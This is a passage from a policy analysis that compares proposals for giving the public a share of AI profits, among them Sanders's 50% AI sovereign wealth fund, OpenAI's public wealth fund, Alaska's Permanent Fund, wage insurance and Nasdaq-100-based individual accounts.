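That proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. Cannon lists him as a supporter of universal basic capital, but his bill would not give individuals their own shares.

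### Sanders's 50% levy

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models, or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to the Treasury for the government to own half the company.

A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. It would have the same cash, staff and data centers, but someone who had owned 10% would now own 5%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, though the company would also owe the fund one share for every new share it issued later. Raising money by selling shares would therefore become more expensive for existing owners, because the company would have to give away a share for each one it sold.

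Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Alphabet would have to decide where its search engine ends and its AI begins, and three months seems far too short for that.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is consistent with a payout of 5% of $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Checks of that size would use up the whole payout, leaving nothing for health care, education and housing, which the bill also lists among the fund's uses. Congress would have to approve the spending, so it could pay less or nothing.

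The source of the cash is less clear. Fast-growing technology companies tend to pay small dividends or none, and under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell shares. For the fund to collect $350 billion a year in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. The commission running the fund could still choose to sell shares, but it would give up some of its votes.

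Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true only in that the government would not have paid for the shares. If the share price halved and stayed there, a 5% payout would fall to about $515 a person.

Most people would still gain on paper. Each person's part of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600. Someone with $41,200 of shares in the covered companies would lose half of that and break even, and most Americans own much less. This assumes that the law itself would not reduce the companies' value, which is doubtful. Shareholders would probably also sue, arguing that the government was taking their property without compensation.

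Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the levy would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat many companies that moved abroad as American, including those that kept their management and a quarter of their staff in the United States. It would do less to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. They could not own shares in the covered companies, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

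The commission would vote the fund's shares and place directors on company boards. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not high returns. The directors could pursue these goals even if that reduced the company's profits. For example, delaying a dangerous model might protect the public but reduce everyone's dividend.

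Sanders wants the public to have decision-making power in AI companies. After he announced his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman visited him and said that the public should have equity in these companies, but not 50%. Sanders's team replied that the public needed half to have that power, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground*.

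Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse with this Congress in early January.

### What OpenAI and Altman have proposed

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Nathan Gardels quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

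The passage on a public fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) does not specify the fund's size, how payouts would be set, or who would vote its shares. It leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the initial money would come from. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Altman had made a much more specific proposal five years earlier, in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. His American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies each year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, paid in cash. Over ten years, the levy on companies would transfer about 22% of each one to the fund. Every adult citizen would receive both money and shares each year, so the plan was partly a common fund and partly a way to build up individual holdings.

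Altman estimated that each adult could get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He assumed that company and land values would roughly double, before allowing for the effect of the new taxes. This is far more than Sanders's $1,000, partly because Altman would have taxed large companies in every industry, as well as land.

OpenAI's latest offer is much smaller. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company's shares. The aim was for other AI laboratories to do the same. The shares might go into Trump Accounts or another vehicle for the public.

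OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of the stake's value each year would send each American about $9. Even if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave up a 5% stake, the yearly payment would be only about $100 each.

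### Alaska's fifty-year-old fund

Cannon cites Alaska's Permanent Fund as a precedent for Innovation Accounts, but the fund is much closer to the common funds. Alaskans approved it in 1976, when oil from Prudhoe Bay was about to make the state rich. The state constitution requires Alaska to put at least a quarter of its royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals into the fund. The state can invest that money but can spend only what the investments earn.

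Alaska owned the land under its oil, so it did not have to take anything from shareholders. The federal government lacks that advantage. Alaska's fund also invests in a wide range of assets around the world, which makes residents less dependent on oil. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so its payments would depend on the industry that they are supposed to protect people from. OpenAI's diversified version would be closer to Alaska's.

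Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982 to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. For decades, the state added up the fund's income over five years, took 21% of the total (roughly one average year's income), and divided half of that among eligible residents.

That formula is still law, but it no longer determines the payment. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The next year, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the dividend and that the legislature must approve it each year. Since 2018, a separate law has let the state draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and the state divides that money among the dividend, schools, police and other services.

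| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The figures, which come from Sanders's bill, include one-off energy payments in 2022 and 2024. The 2025 dividend was small because legislators chose to spend the money on other things. The fund held more than $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the bill, and the old formula would have paid well over $3,000.

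Supporters of individual accounts warn about this danger. An Alaskan has no balance to withdraw, sell or leave to an heir, and loses the dividend on moving to another state. Someone with an Innovation Account would presumably keep it after moving, and a legislature could not simply vote to spend the balance on schools. But a baby born in Alaska can join the program without new seed money, and an Alaskan who spends the whole dividend every year will still be eligible for the next one.

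Alaska also offers some evidence on whether regular payments make people stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

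Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that spending from the dividend created jobs for others. The study is reassuring about a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year, the size Sanders has in mind at first. It provides much less evidence about a payment like Altman's $13,500, which some people could nearly live on.

### When the government is a shareholder

Cannon objects to public stakes because "governments make poor stock-pickers". The Trump administration's results so far don't support this. It has announced 43 deals for shares or the right to acquire them, at a cost of around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Its stake in the chipmaker Intel cost $8.9 billion and was later worth about $41 billion, down from as much as $61 billion shortly before. But one large gain is weak evidence that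 the government is good at picking stocks.

Neither large proposal requires picking stocks. Sanders's fund would take a half stake in every company above the sales threshold, and a diversified fund like OpenAI's could follow an index.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expressed a similar worry in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), a collection of senators' views. He said the government might tie itself to one or two companies before a better one came along. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that the risk is especially high now because AI is at an early stage. This is a good argument against accepting 5% of OpenAI alone, but a much weaker one against a broad index fund, which would also buy the better company once it joined the index.

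A public index fund would reduce, but not remove, what Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, called a "built-in conflict of interest". King asked whether a government would pass a rule that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned. If a safety rule cut an AI company's value by $100 billion, Sanders's fund would lose $50 billion. A public index fund with 5% of every listed company would lose $5 billion, and it might recover some of that if the rule protected other businesses.

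The conflict could be serious with AI, because governments may have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the federal government a financial interest in that decision. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, raised a related problem with government contracts, which is that rival bidders might assume officials would favor a company the government partly owned.

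The government already has an interest in company profits, since it collects 21% of them in federal corporate income tax, but few voters connect that revenue with a particular company. If everyone received a yearly check from AI shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cut each person's check by about $100 under Sanders's plan, and people would complain to politicians.

Norway reduces the conflict between owning companies and regulating them by investing its oil fund abroad, so it mostly owns companies that other governments regulate. According to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, the fund manages well over $2 trillion. The United States couldn't do the same and still give the public a large stake in AI, because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

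Sanders would answer King differently. He would expect public ownership to strengthen oversight, because his commission would exist partly to stop companies from harming people. Public ownership might do so, depending on who sits on the commission. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warned that a less benign government could use AI to spy on Americans and reward approved behavior, and that direct government ownership would make this danger greater.

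A fund could give up its votes or buy non-voting shares. Either would address much of Sacks's concern but defeat much of Sanders's purpose. King's conflict would remain because the government would still gain or lose money.

Individual accounts do better on this point, as long as officials can't tell the fund manager how to vote the shares, because the government would then have no shares of its own to protect. The strongest argument against a public fund is therefore about government power, but Cannon makes a weaker one about picking stocks.

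Prospect also reports that economists on the left and right warn that a US fund would add to the national debt, because the government has no surplus to invest. The warning applies to any fund that has to buy its shares, and to Innovation Accounts if the government provides the seed money. A levy paid in shares avoids the borrowing by making existing shareholders pay.

### Who controls the capital

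*Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over the assets that produce the income. Universal basic income ranks near the bottom because people receive cash and can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A public wealth fund gives somewhat more control because the state can vote as a shareholder and can still collect dividends if a company moves abroad.

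Universal basic capital gives people more direct control than a public fund does, since they own the shares themselves and don't need the state to pass on the dividends. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens physical switches that could shut down some of the machines. They recognize the immense risks but use the example to show what direct control would mean. If robots did all the work, people could no longer strike, and the switches might give them back some of that bargaining power.

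Innovation Accounts would probably rank lower on this scale than their name suggests, because the fund manager would normally vote the shares. A democratic government that actively voted its shares might give citizens more influence over AI companies than millions of small accounts would. Trammell and Ho acknowledge this about individual ownership in general.

Control matters most to people who doubt that governments will keep paying citizens whose work is no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. Still, they understand why someone might want a firmer guarantee than the goodwill of voters and the wealthy.

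A government could also give people cash and let them buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why it might not leave the choice to them: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may give the richest too much power over everyone else, and a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply or in private companies that small investors can't buy into. The third reason favors a common fund over individual accounts. The first two favor limits on selling, because someone who sells a stake to pay the rent loses those savings, and the buyer will often be richer.

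The proposals deal with selling in quite different ways:

| Proposal | What a person holds | What a person can spend or sell |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Nothing individually | Any payment that Congress approves |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund | Nothing individually | The yearly dividend |
| Bruenig's fund | One share of the common fund | The dividend, but not the share |
| Altman's 2021 fund | Money and company shares received each year | What has already arrived, but not future payments |
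| Innovation Accounts | An individual investment account | Gains at set intervals; Cannon does not say whether the seed money too |

Bruenig's design, which Fortune (2024) described after Trump proposed a US wealth fund, is a compromise in which everyone would own a share and receive a dividend, but nobody could sell their share.

A ban on selling achieves little if people can borrow against the income. A lender could offer someone $5,000 today in return for the next ten years of $1,000 dividends, and a person in enough financial trouble might accept. Altman wanted to make such deals unenforceable, and Trammell and Ho note that Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security. But the same rule would stop people from borrowing against future dividends to pay tuition or put a deposit on a shop, the kind of use Cannon has in mind for the accounts.

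## The case for income support, and the case for waiting

Individual accounts and public funds both give people a claim on future investment returns. Some people who worry about AI and jobs would rather pay displaced workers an income or spend the money on services such as health care. Others think it is too early to create any large new program.

### Too little, and possibly too late

A worker on $60,000 a year loses $5,000 of pay for each month out of work, the same amount as Cannon's larger deposit. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people laid off from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off people, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Emptying a $5,000 account would therefore replace only the pay lost in that extra month, and a holder who could withdraw only the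 gains would have about $725 after two years of 7% growth.

Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have usually waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Because the accounts would hold stocks, their value could be lowest when people lose their jobs and most need the money, whereas unemployment benefits don't shrink with the market.

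Some critics would put services first. An essay about the children's accounts in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that families who struggle to pay for housing or childcare face "constraints that no index fund can resolve". The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the law that created Trump Accounts will also cut projected Medicaid spending by about $1.2 trillion over ten years. Those cuts don't fund the accounts, but Medicaid and the accounts draw on the same federal budget. The $270 billion for Cannon's smaller accounts would be enough to reverse a little over a fifth of the Medicaid reduction.

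### Wage insurance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to slow job losses first and to provide long-term income if that fails. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests training grants, tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which covers the difference in salary for people who have to take a lower-paying job.

Suppose an illustrator who earned $60,000 loses that job and can find only one that pays $45,000. Full wage insurance would add $15,000 a year, while a $5,000 account would provide a few hundred dollars. The insurance would also give the illustrator a reason to take the new job now and start learning a different career, when they might otherwise spend months looking for work that no longer exists.

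Many laid-off workers take a pay cut when they find new work. Infobae reports official figures on people who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 and then found full-time work. About 49% of them earned as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey.

If a government covered the whole difference, the illustrator would have no financial reason to prefer a $55,000 job to a $45,000 one, and employers could get away with offering less. It could instead pay half the difference for two years. The illustrator would then get $15,000 in total and still gain from finding better pay.

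Wage insurance doesn't help people who find no job, or graduates who never got a first job and so have no old salary to insure. An account for every adult would reach both groups, though with much less money. The $270 billion would have come to about $36,500 each if it had been shared among only the roughly 7.4 million people laid off for any reason from 2023 through 2025.

Amodei expects a significant fraction of workers to need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. He mentions a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund it. He also mentions universal capital accounts, so he does not oppose Cannon's general idea.

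Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion page to the essay, ties its proposed measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic would offer wage insurance, open the existing capital accounts to more people, and allow the accounts to hold stakes in AI companies, of which Anthropic is one. At about 10%, its priority would be larger unemployment benefits. It would consider a basic income or a public wealth fund only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic therefore proposes the accounts for its mildest scenario, in which most people still have wages and can afford to leave an investment alone.

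### The AI Dividend

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member then running for Congress, proposed cash payments that would begin only if AI displaced large numbers of workers. He told Semafor in April 2026 that the country needed "an insurance policy". Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) lists three sources of money: public stakes in leading AI companies, changes to tax rules that encourage investment in AI, and a "token tax" on AI use. Tokens are small chunks of text that AI models read and write, and companies often charge by the token.

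Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* proposes that the payments start automatically in response to certain economic changes, including a sustained fall in labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), falling pay in affected industries, and a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. Some of the revenue would also go to retraining and public oversight of AI.

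Choosing the triggers for an AI dividend would be hard. In November 2026 the US labor force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, and participation had fallen to 61.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). Economists cited retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons. A sensitive trigger could start the dividend because baby boomers were retiring, while a cautious one could leave displaced workers waiting for months.

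### The $5,000 checks

President Trump's offer of $5,000 to every adult citizen had no such triggers. He made it on 9 September at a Republican convention in Dallas, on the condition that the party kept both houses of Congress. The checks would have cost about $1.22 trillion, based on a Census Bureau estimate of 245.3 million adult citizens (Matthews, 2026, *Donald Trump dangles $5,000 checks in last speech before midterms*). Trump also said people would have to spend the money in the United States, but he did not say how the government would enforce that.

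The Trump administration never settled on how to fund the $5,000 checks. Trump suggested economic growth, and Vice President JD Vance suggested tariffs. Customs duties raised $173.2 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, about a seventh of the cost, according to *Trump's $5,000 Dividend Proposal Uncertain Following Midterm Elections* (Rowland, 2026). In a survey cited in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress* (Gioino, 2026), 57% of registered voters doubted that Trump would deliver the checks even if Republicans won.

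Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo pagará Donald Trump los 5 mil dólares que prometió?* (2026) reported, citing CNN, that the White House neither confirmed nor canceled the checks when asked about them afterward. Trump had suggested two other payments since February 2025, one funded by savings in government spending and a $2,000 check funded by tariffs, but Americans received neither.

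The checks would have reached a laid-off worker much sooner than gains from an account. But a single payment doesn't provide a continuing income, and most of the $1.22 trillion would have gone to people who still had their jobs. The checks also required a new law, as federally funded Innovation Accounts would.

### The case for waiting

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, argued in the same Semafor article that a large new entitlement would be premature and too expensive. He was responding to Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income" paid by the federal government, not to a proposal for accounts. Bourne put the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget. That estimate is a little low, since paying all roughly 340 million people in the country would cost nearly $4.1 trillion.

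The cost objection is much weaker against Innovation Accounts. Giving every adult $1,000 once would cost about 7% of Bourne's yearly figure. Bores's plan would cost little until its triggers were met, but could then be enormously expensive.

Bourne also says that people who received payments in American basic income trials worked less and had more leisure, with little sign of better entrepreneurship. This is mildly discouraging for Cannon, who hopes some holders will start businesses. But monthly payments are a poor test of her idea, because someone opening a shop needs a lump sum.

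His main economic argument is that people will still have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, as long as there isn't enough computing power to do everything, it makes sense to use AI where its lead is largest and leave other tasks to people. A surgeon who types faster than their assistant still gains by employing the assistant, because this leaves the surgeon more time to operate.

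If this argument is right, people will have useful work to do, but it may not pay well. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models an economy with AGI and capable robots as Y = A F(K, L + M). Output Y depends on technology A, ordinary capital K, and the sum of human labor L and machines M. Because L and M are added, a machine can replace a worker in any job. If a machine that does a bookkeeper's work costs $10,000 a year, an employer has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. As machines become cheaper and more plentiful, wages fall too.

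Amodei has a different reason for doubting comparative advantage, which is that AI may improve faster than people can move to new work. Four years ago, AI models could barely write a coherent line of code. They now write most of the code at major AI companies, and Amodei reports similar gains in fields including mathematics, law and translation. AI can already do a lot of skilled work, so the main uncertainties are how quickly employers will use it to replace people and what those people will do next.

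### What AI has done to jobs so far

The overall numbers support Bourne. US unemployment was 4.3% when he wrote and 4% in November 2026. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January through October, compared with about 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but layoffs remained historically low. The shrinking labor force helps hold unemployment down. Still, the number of people outside it who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, so the low rate doesn't seem to be the result of more people giving up looking for work.

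Layoffs that employers openly blame on AI are also a small part of the total. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Employers laid off about that many people for all reasons in an average month from 2023 through 2025. Goldman also estimates that data centers have added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, though a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

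These announcements are a rough measure. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out jobs that employers quietly stop filling. It also varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

The clearest sign of harm is in hiring. In August, Stanford researchers using payroll records found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations was about 19% lower than among their peers in less exposed jobs, Infobae reports. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off. The researchers found no economy-wide loss of jobs, and Yale's Budget Lab found no link between AI exposure and changes in employment.

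In an OECD survey, employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). Among those that had made AI-related cuts, nearly half said younger workers fared worse, while 9% said older or more experienced workers did.

Once laid off, though, older workers seem to have more trouble finding full-time work. Mei found that those aged 35 and over in AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other laid-off workers to return to full-time work, while younger people in such jobs took about three weeks longer. He had to infer who had lost a job to AI, because the official survey doesn't record this. He scored more than 15,000 laid-off people by how exposed their occupation was to AI, how widely their industry used AI, and whether the employer had abolished the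 position, then counted the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. Some of them surely lost their jobs for other reasons, but they had fared about as well as other laid-off workers before 2023, which makes AI a more plausible cause of the later gap.

Bourne is right that mass unemployment has not happened, and the evidence of harm to young workers is consistent with what he acknowledged in April. Low unemployment now is weaker evidence about the next few years, especially if Briggs is right that companies wait for a recession to automate.

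### Why ownership might need to start early

OpenAI's Sam Altman has moved away from relying on basic income. In May 2026, he told The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough to handle the economic changes AI brings, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), an article for the Basic Income Earth Network. He now favors public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI. He wants people to own part of what AI produces.

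A fixed payment falls behind average income in a growing economy. A payment of $12,000 a year is 15% of an average income of $80,000, but only 7.5% if the average doubles. Congress could prevent this by tying the payment to national income, so this is a better argument against fixed payments than against cash.

Cannon wants the returns to start compounding now. If technology shares doubled while politicians waited for proof of job losses, $1,000 would buy half as many. But today's prices already include the profits investors expect from AI, so buying early does not guarantee a bargain.

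A government can also tax AI profits after they appear, without buying shares beforehand. Bores would rather not have to recover the money after a handful of companies have taken it, so he wants to act now, even though his payments would start later. He and Cannon agree that the matter is urgent and disagree mainly about whether people need shares or cash payments.

### When $1,000 in shares is worth $1,000 in cash

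If people could sell their shares on the first day without taxes or fees, the shares would be worth the same to them as $1,000 in cash, because anyone who preferred cash could sell, and anyone given cash could buy the same fund.

A ban on selling makes little difference to people who already invest. Someone with $10,000 in a similar fund could sell $1,000 of it and spend the money, less any tax on the sale. Someone who puts $200 a month into a retirement plan could skip five payments. The new account would replace what they had sold or not saved, so they would own no more shares than they would have without it.

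For people with expensive debts, locked shares are worth much less than cash. A $1,000 credit card balance at 24% interest grows to about $1,538 in two years, while $1,000 in shares growing at 7% becomes about $1,145. If the holder could withdraw everything after two years, the account would be worth about $745 in cash to them today. If they could only ever withdraw the gains, about $145 every two years, it would be worth roughly $270.

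The account could be worth more than cash to people who want to save but never get around to it, or who would feel obliged to lend a windfall to relatives. It could also be worth more if Congress gave it a tax advantage that ordinary savings lack.

The government or donor spends $1,000 per deposit whether it gives cash or shares, so the case for shares depends on whether limits on withdrawals help more people than they hurt. The limits would mostly hurt people with debts or overdue rent, who are among the least likely to own shares already. A program could let each adult choose between cash and an account, but some of the people who would benefit most from being made to save would probably take the cash.

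## Does a technology index capture the gains from AI?

Much of the value that AI creates goes to people other than the shareholders of technology companies. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million a year answering customers' questions, and an AI service can do the same work for $200,000. The insurer saves $800,000. Most of that will go to its customers as lower premiums if it faces strong competition, and its shareholders will keep it if not. The $200,000 goes to the AI developer, which rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from a chipmaker. Once all three have paid for staff, electricity and buildings, perhaps $60,000 is left as profit. Someone with shares in a technology index fund has a claim on part of the $60,000 and none of the $800,000.

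Those figures are invented, but the real proportions may be even more lopsided. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. AI companies may keep more, since few firms can afford to build the most advanced models, but even several times that share would leave most of the value to others.

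### How Nasdaq builds the index

Nasdaq runs both the exchange and the Nasdaq-100, the index Cannon gives as her example. Under rules that took effect on 1 May (Nasdaq, 2026), a company can join only if its main US listing is on Nasdaq. Financial companies and real estate investment trusts can't join. A company doesn't have to be profitable. Each December, Nasdaq ranks the eligible companies by total market value and chooses 100. A member that falls below 100th place can usually stay for a year if it ranks 125th or higher, which keeps companies near the cutoff from constantly moving in and out.

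Weights also depend on market value, with two adjustments. The first reduces the weight of companies that have sold only a small part of their shares to the public. Nasdaq counts no more than three times the number of freely traded shares. If a company has 10 billion shares and only 1 billion trade freely, Nasdaq weights it as if it had 3 billion.

The second adjustment limits the weight of the largest companies. If any company exceeds 24% of the index, Nasdaq cuts it to 20%. If the companies above 4.5% together make up 48% or more, Nasdaq cuts their combined share to 40%. An account holder would still benefit while one AI company grew to about a quarter of the index, but the fund would then have to sell some of its shares in that company, and the holder would gain less from any later growth. Holders would lose less if the company collapsed, but they would also make less if one developer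 pulled far ahead of the rest, which is when a stake in AI would be worth most.

Newly listed companies normally wait at least three full calendar months before joining the index. Since May, a company large enough to rank among the top 40 members can join after about 15 trading days. Nasdaq wanted to reduce delays while exchanges were trying to attract more big listings, according to The Financial Express' *New Nasdaq rules to include 'fast entry' for new listings* (2026). Nasdaq charges companies to list, so it has a commercial reason to offer them quick entry, whether or not their shares are a good buy for a small saver.

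### What an account would hold

The table shows the ten largest companies in an Invesco fund that follows the index, as of 23 November 2026. The weights come from Lightyear's *Invesco EQQQ Nasdaq 100 full holdings*, and the Alphabet figure combines its two share classes.

| Company | Weight | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 8.88% | Phones and computers |
| Microsoft | 6.46% | Software, cloud computing |
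| Nvidia | 6.13% | AI chips |
| Alphabet | 5.40% | Google search, cloud computing, AI models |
| Amazon | 4.84% | Online retail, cloud computing |
| AMD | 3.84% | Chips |
| Micron | 3.75% | Memory chips |
| Tesla | 3.43% | Electric cars |
| Meta | 3.09% | Social media, AI models |
| Walmart | 2.95% | Supermarkets |

These ten made up about 49% of the fund. Chipmakers of all sizes made up about 27%. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which all develop AI models, made up about 18%, but all four also have large businesses that don't depend on selling AI. A $1,000 account would have held slightly more Walmart stock than SpaceX stock, along with small amounts of Costco, PepsiCo and Starbucks.

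The weights can change quickly. In early November, Nvidia was the largest holding in a fund listed by Stock Alarm, at 8.05%. Its weight then fell during a sell-off in AI shares, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization* reports that Huang has since returned and the shares have rebounded.

Many retirement savers already own much of this. In late November, Apple made up almost 8% of the S&P 500, Microsoft almost 6% and Nvidia around 5%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI stock sell-off puts US retirement savings at risk*. Together, the three account for about $190 of every $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund, compared with $215 in the Nasdaq-100 fund. An index of 100 companies would ordinarily depend much more on its largest companies than an index of 500, but Nasdaq's limits on how much weight large companies can have seem to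 have narrowed the difference.

About 54% of US households have a 401(k), a retirement account offered by an employer, according to Black Enterprise's *AI-Boom Could Put Americans' 401(k) Savings At Risk* (2026). More than 80% of these plans put workers into target-date funds by default. These funds shift toward safer investments as retirement approaches and often hold the same big companies. A worker with $50,000 in an S&P 500 fund would have about $9,500 in Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a $1,000 Innovation Account would add $215 to that amount.

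The two indexes still performed very differently in the first half of 2026, when the Nasdaq-100 rose 19.9% and the S&P 500 rose 9.55%. The largest companies, which are in both indexes, don't explain the gap. According to Moomoo's *Navigating the AI trade with the Nasdaq-100* (2026), an index of only the largest Nasdaq-100 companies rose 1.6%, while an index of chipmakers rose 101%. Compared with an ordinary retirement fund, a technology index is therefore mostly a bigger bet on chipmakers.

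Someone who owns no shares could get a good deal of exposure to AI from an S&P 500 fund. Technology companies made up more than 35% of the index in early November, even after a steep fall, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). That figure excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which officially belong to other sectors. The index also includes banks and other companies that may profit from using AI.

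### Where the leading AI developers stand

As of 5 December 2026, an index holder could own shares in most of the leading American AI developers, though some only as part of a larger company.

| Developer | Listing | In the Nasdaq-100? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Listed | Yes |
| Meta | Listed | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Yes, since July |
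| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November 2026 | From 21 December |
| OpenAI | Not listed | No |

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In August, its finance chief told staff that the company would be public in 2027 (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Once public, OpenAI could join the Nasdaq-100 only if it listed on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so index holders already own a small part of the company indirectly.

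Anthropic will use the fast-entry rule, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). Without it, the company could not have joined before March. Its weight in the index may be modest at first. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the value of its existing shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies about 13 billion shares. The company sold only about 1.1 billion shares in the offering. If Nasdaq counts only those as free to trade, it will weight Anthropic at about a quarter of its full value.

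That weight would rise as founders, employees and early investors became free to sell their shares, and index funds would have to buy more. Innovation Accounts could therefore buy shares from the same people Cannon hopes will pay for the accounts.

Anthropic's founders and private investors have already made the gains that came before its listing. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). In September 2025, private investors had valued the company at $183 billion. It listed at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue. That is roughly eight times as much, though some of the increase was new money from investors. To grow eightfold again, Anthropic would have to be worth about $12 trillion.

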